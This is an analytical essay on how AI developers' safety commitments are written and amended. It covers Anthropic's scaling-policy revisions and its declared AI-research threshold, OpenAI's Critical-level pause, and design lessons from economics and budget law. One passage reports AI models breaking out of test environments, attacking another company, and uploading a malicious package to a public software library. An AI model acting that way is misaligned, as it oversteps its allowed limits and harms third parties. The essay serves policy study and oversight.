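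The first three rows are Anthropic's. The last follows from them and best describes the present situation. Amodei said in November that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic is unlikely to have clear evidence of a safe lead. It is just as unlikely to have strong evidence about every rival's safeguards. Both conditions require evidence to justify a delay, so when the evidence is unclear, development continues.

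In April, version 3.1 added that Anthropic may also pause in other circumstances. In the current text, the company says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even if neither condition is met. This leaves Anthropic free to pause but gives others no grounds to expect that it will.

### The research threshold is declared met

Under Version 3.0, a model would reach the AI research threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities or doubling the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 specified that it meant the rate of progress. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but the two readings differ substantially.

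Anthropic's example uses ninefold annual growth. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years' growth into one, which is 81-fold (9 × 9). If computing still grows threefold, better methods have to supply the other 27-fold, which is three years of ordinary improvement in a single year. Researchers also need computing for their experiments. In a simple model, progress on methods is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and experimental computing, so if computing is fixed, tripling that progress takes nine times as much labour.

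Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used similar reasoning to estimate that AI would have to multiply researchers' labour by about four to nine to double the overall pace of progress, and by perhaps ten to sustain that pace as the easy ideas run out. In the April survey, Anthropic's staff had already estimated an average uplift from AI of 4. Under the productivity reading, the company would have passed the threshold by its staff's estimates in the same month that it ruled that reading out, although such estimates tend to be too high.

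Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was still the latest version in early November, revised the threshold again. Anthropic decided that AI tools would not meet it if they only kept progress at its old pace when it would otherwise have slowed sharply, because the trend might just continue. The threshold is meant to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", which the company admits "has proven difficult to operationalize".

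In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company expressed less certainty in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, that would mean 76-fold growth in a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of 2, and no available measurement could reliably distinguish the two.

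METR published two documents on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and staff interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to AI.

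Anthropic had the right to redact this assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR disclosed this and added that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. Outsiders therefore have METR's judgement but very little evidence to check it against. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted version, concluded that the threshold had probably been crossed.

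Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public. Early that month, it said in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in an amended version on 10 November, the company said it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A document about its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said that this model had not met it. Both statements can be true because the policy counts acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as acceleration it has observed.

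The declaration required very little of Anthropic. Reports on highly capable models must get an outside review, but the company says its newest model is not one. The main commitment to delay also applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. In its next risk report, due by mid-February 2027, Anthropic must discuss whether it meets the safeguards it recommends for the industry at this threshold. Under version 2.2, by contrast, the company could not have continued training and deploying models with dangerous capabilities without adequate safeguards.

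### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's first reason for the rewrite was the "zone of ambiguity" between models that are clearly safe and models that are clearly dangerous. It had supported a long laboratory trial of how much its models helped people with biological work, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies end the company has more powerful models. This delay is a real problem only for reassuring results, because a finding that an old model gave dangerous help would probably apply to its successors as well.

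In May 2025, Anthropic acted despite ambiguous test results because its rule was to apply the safeguards unless it could rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. That rule is much harder to follow if the response is to stop developing new models, since a company could halt for years on evidence that never becomes clear. Ambiguous results are therefore a good reason to set a low standard of proof for responses that cause little disruption and a higher one for more disruptive responses, but a weaker reason to drop the more disruptive responses altogether.

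The company also pointed to slow government action. It had hoped that crossed thresholds would prompt governments to require everyone to adopt safeguards, but Anthropic found that Washington had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. Events since then mostly support this account, because Congress had passed none of the proposed emergency powers by late November. But early supporters of if-then commitments wanted them partly to cover the years before regulation arrived, so slow regulation makes a company's own promise more important as well as harder to keep.

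A third reason was that no single company could achieve the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which found that the highest security level, SL5, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. In version 3.0, however, Anthropic recommends security roughly at SL4, one level lower, for automated AI research. The RAND finding does not show that one company can't reach SL4, though doing so may well be slow and expensive.

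If the required safeguards had proved impossible, Anthropic could still have kept its old promise by pausing. It objected to pausing alone. If one developer stops while others carry on with weak protections, it argued, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. This is the worst outcome in the earlier table of payoffs, where a developer binds itself and its rival races anyway. But Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", and the earlier policy already allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without them. Otherwise, that policy required Anthropic to delay, whereas Version 3.0 requires a delay only if its rivals' position or behaviour gives it a reason.

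The last argument is that a company should find it easier to admit crossing a threshold if doing so doesn't automatically require a pause. A company that would have to stop has a reason not to declare the crossing, or to weaken the required response in advance. Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

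The events of November fit this argument, since Anthropic declared a threshold met nine months after it had greatly reduced the consequences of doing so. But they are not strong evidence for it, because METR had published its findings five days earlier, and a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits and penalties. In August, with the new policy already in force, Anthropic had told the public "not yet" while expressing much less certainty in its private report. The incentive to delay a declaration may be weaker than before, but customers, regulators and rivals still react to one. And if a declaration is easy to make because it requires no action, it is a warning that someone else has to act on, like Britain's COVID-19 alert levels.

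### Whether it was a promise

Karnofsky defends the rewrite by arguing that regulation was always the aim, and that Anthropic always meant to change the policy as it learned more. His 2024 timetable, which ran from voluntary experiments to regulation, supports this. GovAI agrees that the company frameworks became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. But those laws mainly adopted the duty to publish a framework and manage risk under it, and none adopted Anthropic's promise to pause.

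Critics including Mowshowitz and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, reply that Anthropic's staff presented the policy as binding, and that a promise the company can change at will is not a commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that the rewrite "broke promises that many people relied upon when making important decisions". He regards flexibility as the new version's basic design principle.

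The texts support part of each account. Anthropic called its policy a public commitment in 2025, and GovAI also reads the first version as a commitment to pause. But the company had been publishing amendments since 2024, so nobody who followed it closely could have thought the wording was permanent. A reader could reasonably have expected the details to change but the promise to pause to remain.

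It matters whether people relied on the promise to pause, because if they did, Anthropic got something in return for it. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the employers they turned down which practice it was. He does not name the scaling policy. But if safety commitments attract staff, then by the time Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, it had already hired the employees who joined because of it. This is the same time-inconsistency problem, and it can arise without anyone having lied.

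The timing can also be read in two ways. Anthropic said openly that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels". Announcing in advance that a promise will not be kept is more honest than breaking it quietly later, but a company that wanted to avoid a duty about to take effect would do the same. The Bank of England left its 7 per cent threshold in force until unemployment had passed it, whereas Anthropic withdrew its promise less than nine months before declaring the research threshold met.

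In a later post, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz predicted more specifically how developers will treat thresholds. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects the developer to change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He also expects developers to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically hasn't. He would prefer companies to honour thresholds even when a crossing seems not to matter. Anthropic's record gives some support to both predictions. Anthropic downgraded the autonomy threshold because the capability seemed less dangerous than it had thought, and it activated ASL-3 without having established that a model had crossed the threshold.

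Not every amendment loosened the policy. Version 3.2 gave the trust power over outside reviews, which the company could otherwise have arranged to suit itself. Version 3.3 lowered the harm required by the threshold for novel weapons from damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19 to damage comparable with it or worse. But it also raised the capability required, from significantly helping a team to replacing scarce expert knowledge. Someone would need to check the same model against both versions of the threshold to find out which is stricter.

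### Thresholds people would once have set

Another criticism applies to the whole industry. Some people argue for "retroactive if-then commitments", in which developers ask what thresholds they would have accepted a few years ago, check which of them AI has since passed, and carry out the responses they would have committed to. The purpose is to counter habituation. Each new model is only a little more alarming than the last, so people can gradually accept a change they would have refused all at once.

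A person who was asked in 2023 what should stop AI development might have named a model that broke out of its test environment and attacked another company. OpenAI's models did that in 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the real public library of Python software the same year (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Another natural choice would have been AI that doubled the speed of AI progress. None of these events brought a general halt.

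Nobody can check what people would have agreed to beforehand, so anyone can now claim they would have drawn the line at whatever has just happened. Old thresholds can also be bad. Many people would once have been alarmed by a model that passed professional exams, but models have done so for years without a catastrophe. Anthropic gave a similar reason for downgrading its autonomy threshold, saying it had picked the line before it understood the threat.

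Anthropic's published policies avoid the first difficulty, since nobody has to guess what the company would have promised in 2023 or 2025. A company that learns an old threshold was mistaken should be able to say what it learned. Anthropic did this for autonomy and for insiders. For the pause, its explanation was mostly about competitors and governments, and hardly about the danger being smaller than it had believed. The retroactive argument is strongest there, because the reasons for wanting the safeguard had not gone away.

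### New promises in November 2026

On 30 November, less than three weeks after declaring the research threshold met, Anthropic committed to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and to delay its next training run by at least six weeks.

According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei said no particular incident prompted the delay. The company would use the time to improve its security and its models' alignment, and would extend the delay if not satisfied with its progress by January. He called the six-week delay "substantial" in an industry where American companies are so close together.

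The delay departs from the reasoning behind version 3.0. Anthropic is holding back a training run although neither of the conditions in its appendix appears to be met and no rival has promised to do the same. Its share price rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, eleven days after the company's stock market debut. Many things move a newly listed share, but investors evidently did not treat a short pause as a disaster. Lifland estimates that this pause delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, and investors might react differently to a longer one.

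Neither step is yet a trigger in the sense of the 2023 policy. The waiting period comes closest, because it has a clear starting point and a fixed length, although Anthropic decides which models count as new. The training delay is less defined. In January Anthropic will have to decide whether its security and alignment have improved enough to begin training, but it has published no standard for that decision. Amodei describes both as first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time".

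## Rules for changing a trigger

If Anthropic turns its training delay into a formal trigger, it will also have to decide who may change the terms, and when. The pressure to change them will be strongest once the trigger fires. Suppose a halt would cost a developer 20 units and the trigger has a 10 per cent chance of firing this year. The expected cost is 2 units, and if several developers have signed up, none of them knows which one will have to halt. After the trigger fires, one company faces the full 20. The harm the halt might prevent is still only a probability, spread over people who mostly don't know they are at risk. If the halt does prevent the harm, the company won't be able to identify anyone it saved.

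Mengesha notes that companies resist precise triggers from the start because vagueness helps them bargain with regulators and competitors. False alarms then add to the pressure to relax the rules.

A developer also has a good reason to reopen the terms, because by the time it reaches a threshold it has learned how the model behaves and which safeguards work. These findings can justify a different response. The burden of the response is a weaker reason to change it, because the people who agreed to it could usually have foreseen that burden.

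### OpenAI reaches its Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. If a model reached that level, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified good enough safeguards. It had not yet specified them, and it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical.

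According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. It paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in one stage of training for its latest models and a hold on its largest planned run of that kind. The company also said it would revise the framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release, and it released the model two days later.

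Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety. OpenAI spent part of the two-week pause isolating its training systems from the internet and extending its monitoring. But the pause followed the Hugging Face incident, so it can't be attributed to the threshold alone. OpenAI also continued smaller-scale training while the larger run was on hold, so development did not stop entirely. Because OpenAI wrote the missing standard itself, it decided when the restrictions would end. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the planned revision to models approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. Readers of the 2025 framework could not have worked out how long a pause would last after a Critical result.

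### Incomplete contracts

Oliver Hart, working with Sanford Grossman and John Moore in the 1980s, developed an economic theory of agreements with gaps like this one. No contract covers every case, because the parties can't foresee everything, writing down what they do foresee takes time, and a court may be unable to check whether some of the conditions hold. In the uncovered cases, the outcome depends on who has the right to decide, which economists call residual control.

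That right affects what people do beforehand. Suppose a supplier could spend 60 on a machine that makes parts worth 100 to one buyer and nothing to anyone else. Once the supplier has bought it, the buyer can reopen the price, and they might split the 100 evenly. The supplier would get 50 and lose 10. A supplier who expects this won't buy the machine, even though the parts are worth 40 more than it costs. If the developer alone can rewrite its promise, a rival deciding whether to invest in safeguards is in the same position as the supplier.

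But renegotiation is often harmless. Michael Roberts and Amir Sufi found in 2009 that companies and their lenders renegotiated more than 90 per cent of long-term loan agreements before they were due, rarely because the borrower was in distress. Many loans include covenants, such as a limit on debt relative to earnings. If a borrower breaches one, the lender gains the right to demand repayment, but usually grants a waiver in return for a concession such as a fee or stricter terms. Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton explained in 1992 why it can be efficient for control to pass to the investor when things go badly.

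An AI trigger could work like a covenant. When it fired, the right to decide on a response would pass from the developer to a regulator or an independent board, which could order a halt or accept something milder. This suits cases where nobody can write a good response in advance. It depends on finding someone competent to decide who does not share the developer's interest in continuing.

### When an escape clause beats a rigid rule

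In Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model of the choice between a binding rule and freedom to decide, a government hands monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. The government can overrule the banker, but only by accepting a fixed penalty. After a small economic shock, overruling is not worth the penalty, so the banker follows the strict policy. After a very large shock it would be worth it, so the banker relaxes the policy just enough to avoid being overruled. Lohmann showed that the best penalty is above zero but not prohibitive.

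The earlier table of payoffs for an AI developer illustrates the logic. If its rival expects it to stop at the danger point, the developer gets 6 by stopping and 8 by breaking its word. If the rival expects it to continue and races, the developer gets 3 by continuing. Suppose one in ten firings of the trigger is a serious mistake, and stopping in those cases lowers the developer's payoff by 40. An escape clause lets the developer continue if it accepts a penalty of 10.

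| Arrangement | Correct firing (90%) | Mistaken firing (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid rule | 6 | 6 − 40 = −34 | 2 |
| Full discretion | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Escape clause with a penalty of 10 | 6 | 8 − 10 = −2 | 5.2 |

With full discretion, the developer always continues, and the rival knows it. The rigid rule keeps the rival's trust but does great damage one time in ten. Under the escape clause, if the trigger fires correctly, the developer would gain 2 and lose 10 by breaking its promise, so it stops. If the trigger fires by mistake, the developer gains 42 and loses 10 by continuing, so it continues. The example assumes that the rival still invests in safeguards when it expects the developer to stop nine times out of ten.

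Any penalty between 2 and 42 would separate the two cases. Below 2, the clause amounts to full discretion, and above 42 it amounts to a rigid rule. If a developer accepts the penalty, outsiders can also infer that it probably believes its own argument for continuing. In Lohmann's model the government never has to overrule the banker, so an escape clause may affect behaviour even if nobody uses it.

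For advanced AI, the temptation could be far greater than 2. If continuing were worth 50 to the developer in the example, the penalty would have to exceed 50, and a company might be unable to pay it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. A penalty reassures other countries only if it exceeds what even an aggressive government would expect to gain by breaking its promise, and that gain grows as AI shifts power towards the country that has it. Leaders and their aims also change, so a sincere promise today may not bind later leaders. The paper therefore also considers measures that would make breaking the promise difficult or impossible, rather than only penalizing it.

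### The Budget Control Act of 2011

In August 2011 the United States adopted a trigger with consequences so unpleasant that it was never supposed to fire. In exchange for a higher limit on federal debt, the Budget Control Act capped annual appropriations (the spending Congress approves each year) for a decade, saving about $900 billion. It also gave a committee of six Democrats and six Republicans until late November to find at least another $1.2 trillion in savings.

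If the committee failed, automatic cuts would make up the $1.2 trillion. The law counted 18 per cent of that as savings on interest, which left $984 billion in cuts, or about $109 billion a year for nine years. Half would come from defence and half from other programmes, so both parties would have something to lose. Social Security and Medicaid were exempt, and the cut to Medicare payments could not exceed 2 per cent.

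The committee gave up in November 2011. Both parties disliked the automatic cuts, but Republicans disliked tax rises more, and Democrats disliked deep cuts to health and pension programmes more. A threat like this works only if everyone who can block a deal prefers the available deal to the threatened outcome. Just before the cuts were due in January 2013, Congress delayed them by two months and reduced the first year's total by $24 billion. The remaining $85 billion of cuts took effect on 1 March.

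Relief came fastest where the harm was most visible. In April the aviation agency put air-traffic controllers on unpaid leave, which delayed flights across the country. Within a week, Congress passed a law letting the agency move up to $253 million from other accounts to end the leave. Research grants and nursery places for poor children, whose loss was less visible, got no similar relief.

Four two-year deals then raised the spending caps. The automatic cuts to annual appropriations came to roughly $90 billion a year.

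| Deal | Budget years | Caps raised by | Share of the automatic cut restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2014–15 | $63 billion | 35% |
| 2015 | 2016–17 | $80 billion | 44% |
| 2018 | 2018–19 | $296 billion | 164% |
| 2019 | 2020–21 | About $320 billion | 178% |

The last two deals raised spending above even the original 2011 caps, so they restored more than the whole cut. The caps expired after 2021, but the 2 per cent cut to Medicare payments stayed in place, apart from a suspension during the Covid-19 pandemic. Congress repeatedly extended that cut, now into the 2030s, and used the savings expected in those later years to offset immediate spending increases.

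The trigger failed to force a deal, but it reduced spending for several years, even though most of Congress disliked how it did so. The cuts took effect unless both chambers and the president agreed on a new law, and until 2018 they agreed on only partial relief. A company that can amend its own safety framework does not need that kind of agreement to change a trigger.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

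In their frameworks, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each give a rival's weaker safeguards as a reason for relaxing their own. The table compares OpenAI's framework of April 2025 with Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026).

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| What can loosen the safeguards | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Other models have similar capabilities and weaker safeguards or security |
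| Evidence | OpenAI must rigorously confirm it | Part of the company's own risk assessment |
| Effect on overall risk | Must not rise meaningfully, in OpenAI's judgement | Remaining risk must be acceptable, in the company's judgement |
| Announcement | Required | The clause requires none |
| Lower limit | Must stay more protective than the rival | For security, matching similar models can be enough |

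OpenAI's clause is stricter because the company must justify and announce any relaxation as an exception, while Google DeepMind treats rivals' conduct as an ordinary factor in each decision. For models that speed up AI research, Google DeepMind does not list rivals' models as a factor in judging safeguards on use, but it may still consider rivals' level of security.

Google DeepMind (2025) argued that some safeguards do little good unless everyone adopts them, and called security a collective-action problem for this reason. Refusing to help a criminal protects few people if the criminal can already get the same help from another company's model. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause nevertheless drew criticism as soon as it appeared.

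One release could loosen safeguards across the industry. Suppose three companies each require their models to block 90 per cent of attempts to obtain dangerous help, and a newcomer releases an equally capable model that blocks only 60 per cent. The first company has a clause like OpenAI's and lowers its requirement to 65 per cent. The second, which weighs rivals' conduct as Google DeepMind does, lowers its requirement to 60. The third follows the majority of its rivals. It would not have changed its requirement because of the newcomer alone, but now all three rivals are at 65 or below, so it moves to 65 as well.

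If an attacker tries all the models and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent, before the newcomer arrives. It rises to 56 per cent with the newcomer and to 85 per cent after the other companies react. In practice one trick may work on several models, in which case the reactions add less. But weakening safeguards at more companies can still do harm after one company's are already weak. Neither clause requires a company to restore its old standard if the newcomer fixes its model. A better version would end each relaxation after a few months unless an outsider confirmed that the rival's safeguards were still weaker.

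### Who has to agree to a change

The default, meaning what happens if nobody acts, is probably the most important design choice. Under the Budget Control Act, inaction meant cuts. For an AI halt, the equivalent default would keep development stopped until an outside body accepts the safeguards, whereas OpenAI's halt ended once OpenAI had specified its own safeguards. A strict default applies even when it is a mistake, as when the automatic cuts hit useful and wasteful programmes alike. People can also get around it by relabelling what they do. War funding was outside the spending caps, so Congress used it to pay for some of the military's ordinary running costs. A developer might likewise describe continued training as evaluation.

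Notice periods give others time to respond before a change takes effect. A country that leaves the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must give three months' notice and explain which extraordinary events have led it to withdraw. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it a day before it took effect. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and claimed it needed to wait only one more day. Notice should therefore lapse if the party doesn't use it. The notice period should also be at least as long as the response the trigger requires. If a trigger requires a six-month pause and the developer can amend it with three months' notice, the developer can cut the pause in half. The drawback is that a rule stays in force until the notice runs out, even if everyone agrees it is wrong.

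Requiring published reasons is less burdensome. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Reasons published after a change can't prevent it, but critics and regulators can check them. Full explanations may reveal commercial or security secrets, and a developer can satisfy the rule with vague wording or by calling a substantial change a clarification. Readers may also miss a little-publicized amendment. The newsletter post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that version 3.1 was the only one the company published without a press release. A stronger rule would require the developer to apply both the old and new wording to its last few models and publish any differences in the results.

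Requiring outside consent gives another body a share in the decision. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, the government may direct the Bank's interest-rate policy in extreme economic circumstances, but the order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it. No government has used the power. Because approval comes after the order, ministers can act quickly in an emergency but still have to defend the decision. However, whoever holds a veto can use it to extract unrelated concessions or take too long to decide, and a company that chooses its own overseer can choose a lenient one. Germany solved the problem of leniency for its emergency brake by setting the threshold in federal law, so that the states that had been loosening it no longer controlled it.

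Law can also limit a company's freedom to change parts of its own framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal duties, including those under the EU's AI Act. Its Preparedness Framework can go further than the law requires, and OpenAI can rewrite that one much more freely. A halt at the Critical level would therefore be harder for OpenAI to drop if a statute or a contract with the government also required it.

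### What may change, and when

Graded levels let a party under pressure step down to a milder response instead of abandoning the whole commitment. The American bank rules of 1991 sort banks into five groups by capital. A bank that falls below the second group must submit a plan to restore its capital and must limit its growth, and regulators must normally close a bank within 90 days if its capital falls to 2 per cent of assets. But more levels create more boundaries to dispute, and banks can delay falling into a lower group by recognising bad loans late. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2011 that the rules had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund, partly because capital falls only after a bank is in trouble. OpenAI's framework had no step between ordinary development and a halt at the Critical level. A middle level that allowed small experiments in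 isolated systems but no large training runs would have been close to what the company did, and outsiders could have checked whether it complied.

Expiry dates remove outdated rules, but they also mean that a rule ends unless someone renews it. The spending caps ended after 2021 without Congress having to vote to abolish them. A developer that dislikes a trigger could likewise wait for it to expire or delay a launch until just afterwards. An expiry date is safer on an exception than on the trigger. A direction to the Bank of England lasts at most three months, even if Parliament approves it, and then the Bank's normal duties resume. Short exceptions do require the government to make its case again if the emergency continues.

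The most direct defence against last-minute changes is to ban them. The Venice Commission, which advises European countries on constitutional law, recommends against changing the basic elements of electoral law in the year before an election. Turkey's constitution has a similar rule: changes to electoral law don't apply to elections held within a year. Such a ban still allows changes shortly before the one-year period starts. In March 2022, Turkey's parliament lowered the vote threshold for winning seats from 10 to 7 per cent and changed how alliances share seats. The new rules applied to the next election because it took place thirteen months later.

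Unlike an election, an indicator's crossing of its threshold has no date set in advance, so an AI developer would have to start the ban on amendments when the indicator came within some distance of the threshold. A ban meant to guarantee a year without amendments would have to begin at 55 per cent of the threshold if the indicator doubled every 14 months, and at one sixteenth if it doubled every three months, as TasteVal's main measure recently has. The indicator might already be at one sixteenth when the developer wrote the rule, in which case the developer could never repair a bad test. The developer could also postpone the ban by postponing the measurement. A more workable version would allow changes that make the trigger stricter at any time, and apply looser terms only to models whose training begins after the next outside review.

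### Telling learning from retreat

No procedure can settle whether a particular change is good, but a useful test is whether the parties would have accepted it before anyone knew that the trigger would fire. At that point, nobody could have favoured the change merely to avoid an imminent burden.

The Bank of England's new guidance in 2014 easily passes this test, because the Bank had promised only to reconsider when unemployment reached 7 per cent. Congress's rescue of the airports does badly, because hardly anyone in 2011 would have agreed to exempt whichever programme produced the most visible queues. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause is harder to defend than its smaller corrections, because everyone knew in 2023 that it had rivals.

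OpenAI's conduct gives a mixed result. Its 2025 framework already allowed development to resume once proper safeguards existed, so readers could have accepted in advance a restart under stricter controls. They would have been much less likely to accept the company writing the standard after the dangerous model existed and while its release was pending, and then judging for itself whether it had met that standard.

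A late change to a trigger is limited evidence that a company is retreating from its commitment, because companies also learn most about a danger as they approach it. Suppose a company amends a trigger once in the two years before the trigger fires. If it learns at a steady rate, the chance that the amendment falls in the last three months is one in eight. If it is trying to avoid its commitment, the chance might be 80 per cent. Someone who began with even odds and saw a late amendment would then put the probability of retreat at 86 per cent. But if honest learning would produce a late amendment 40 per cent of the time, the probability of retreat falls to 67 per cent, which is too low to conclude that the company is retreating without examining its reasons.

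The test concerns a hypothetical past, so each side can give the answer that suits it. The parties can reduce this problem by listing, when they write the trigger, the findings that would justify changing it. For the bioweapons trigger, one finding might be that 100 novices tried the harmless substitute task with the model's help and no more than four succeeded. "A competitor is close behind" would be on the list only if everyone had accepted it as a reason from the start. If a finding isn't on the list, reviewers could judge the proposed wording without knowing the indicator's latest value, although they might guess it for a famous model.

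A developer can also show that it has learned something by carrying out the response it promised for the current model and applying the new terms only to later models. An amendment that really offers a better test or safeguard will still be worth having for the next model. The developer would have to carry out a response it now thinks is mistaken, so the rule would need an escape clause, with a penalty, for cases where that burden is extreme.
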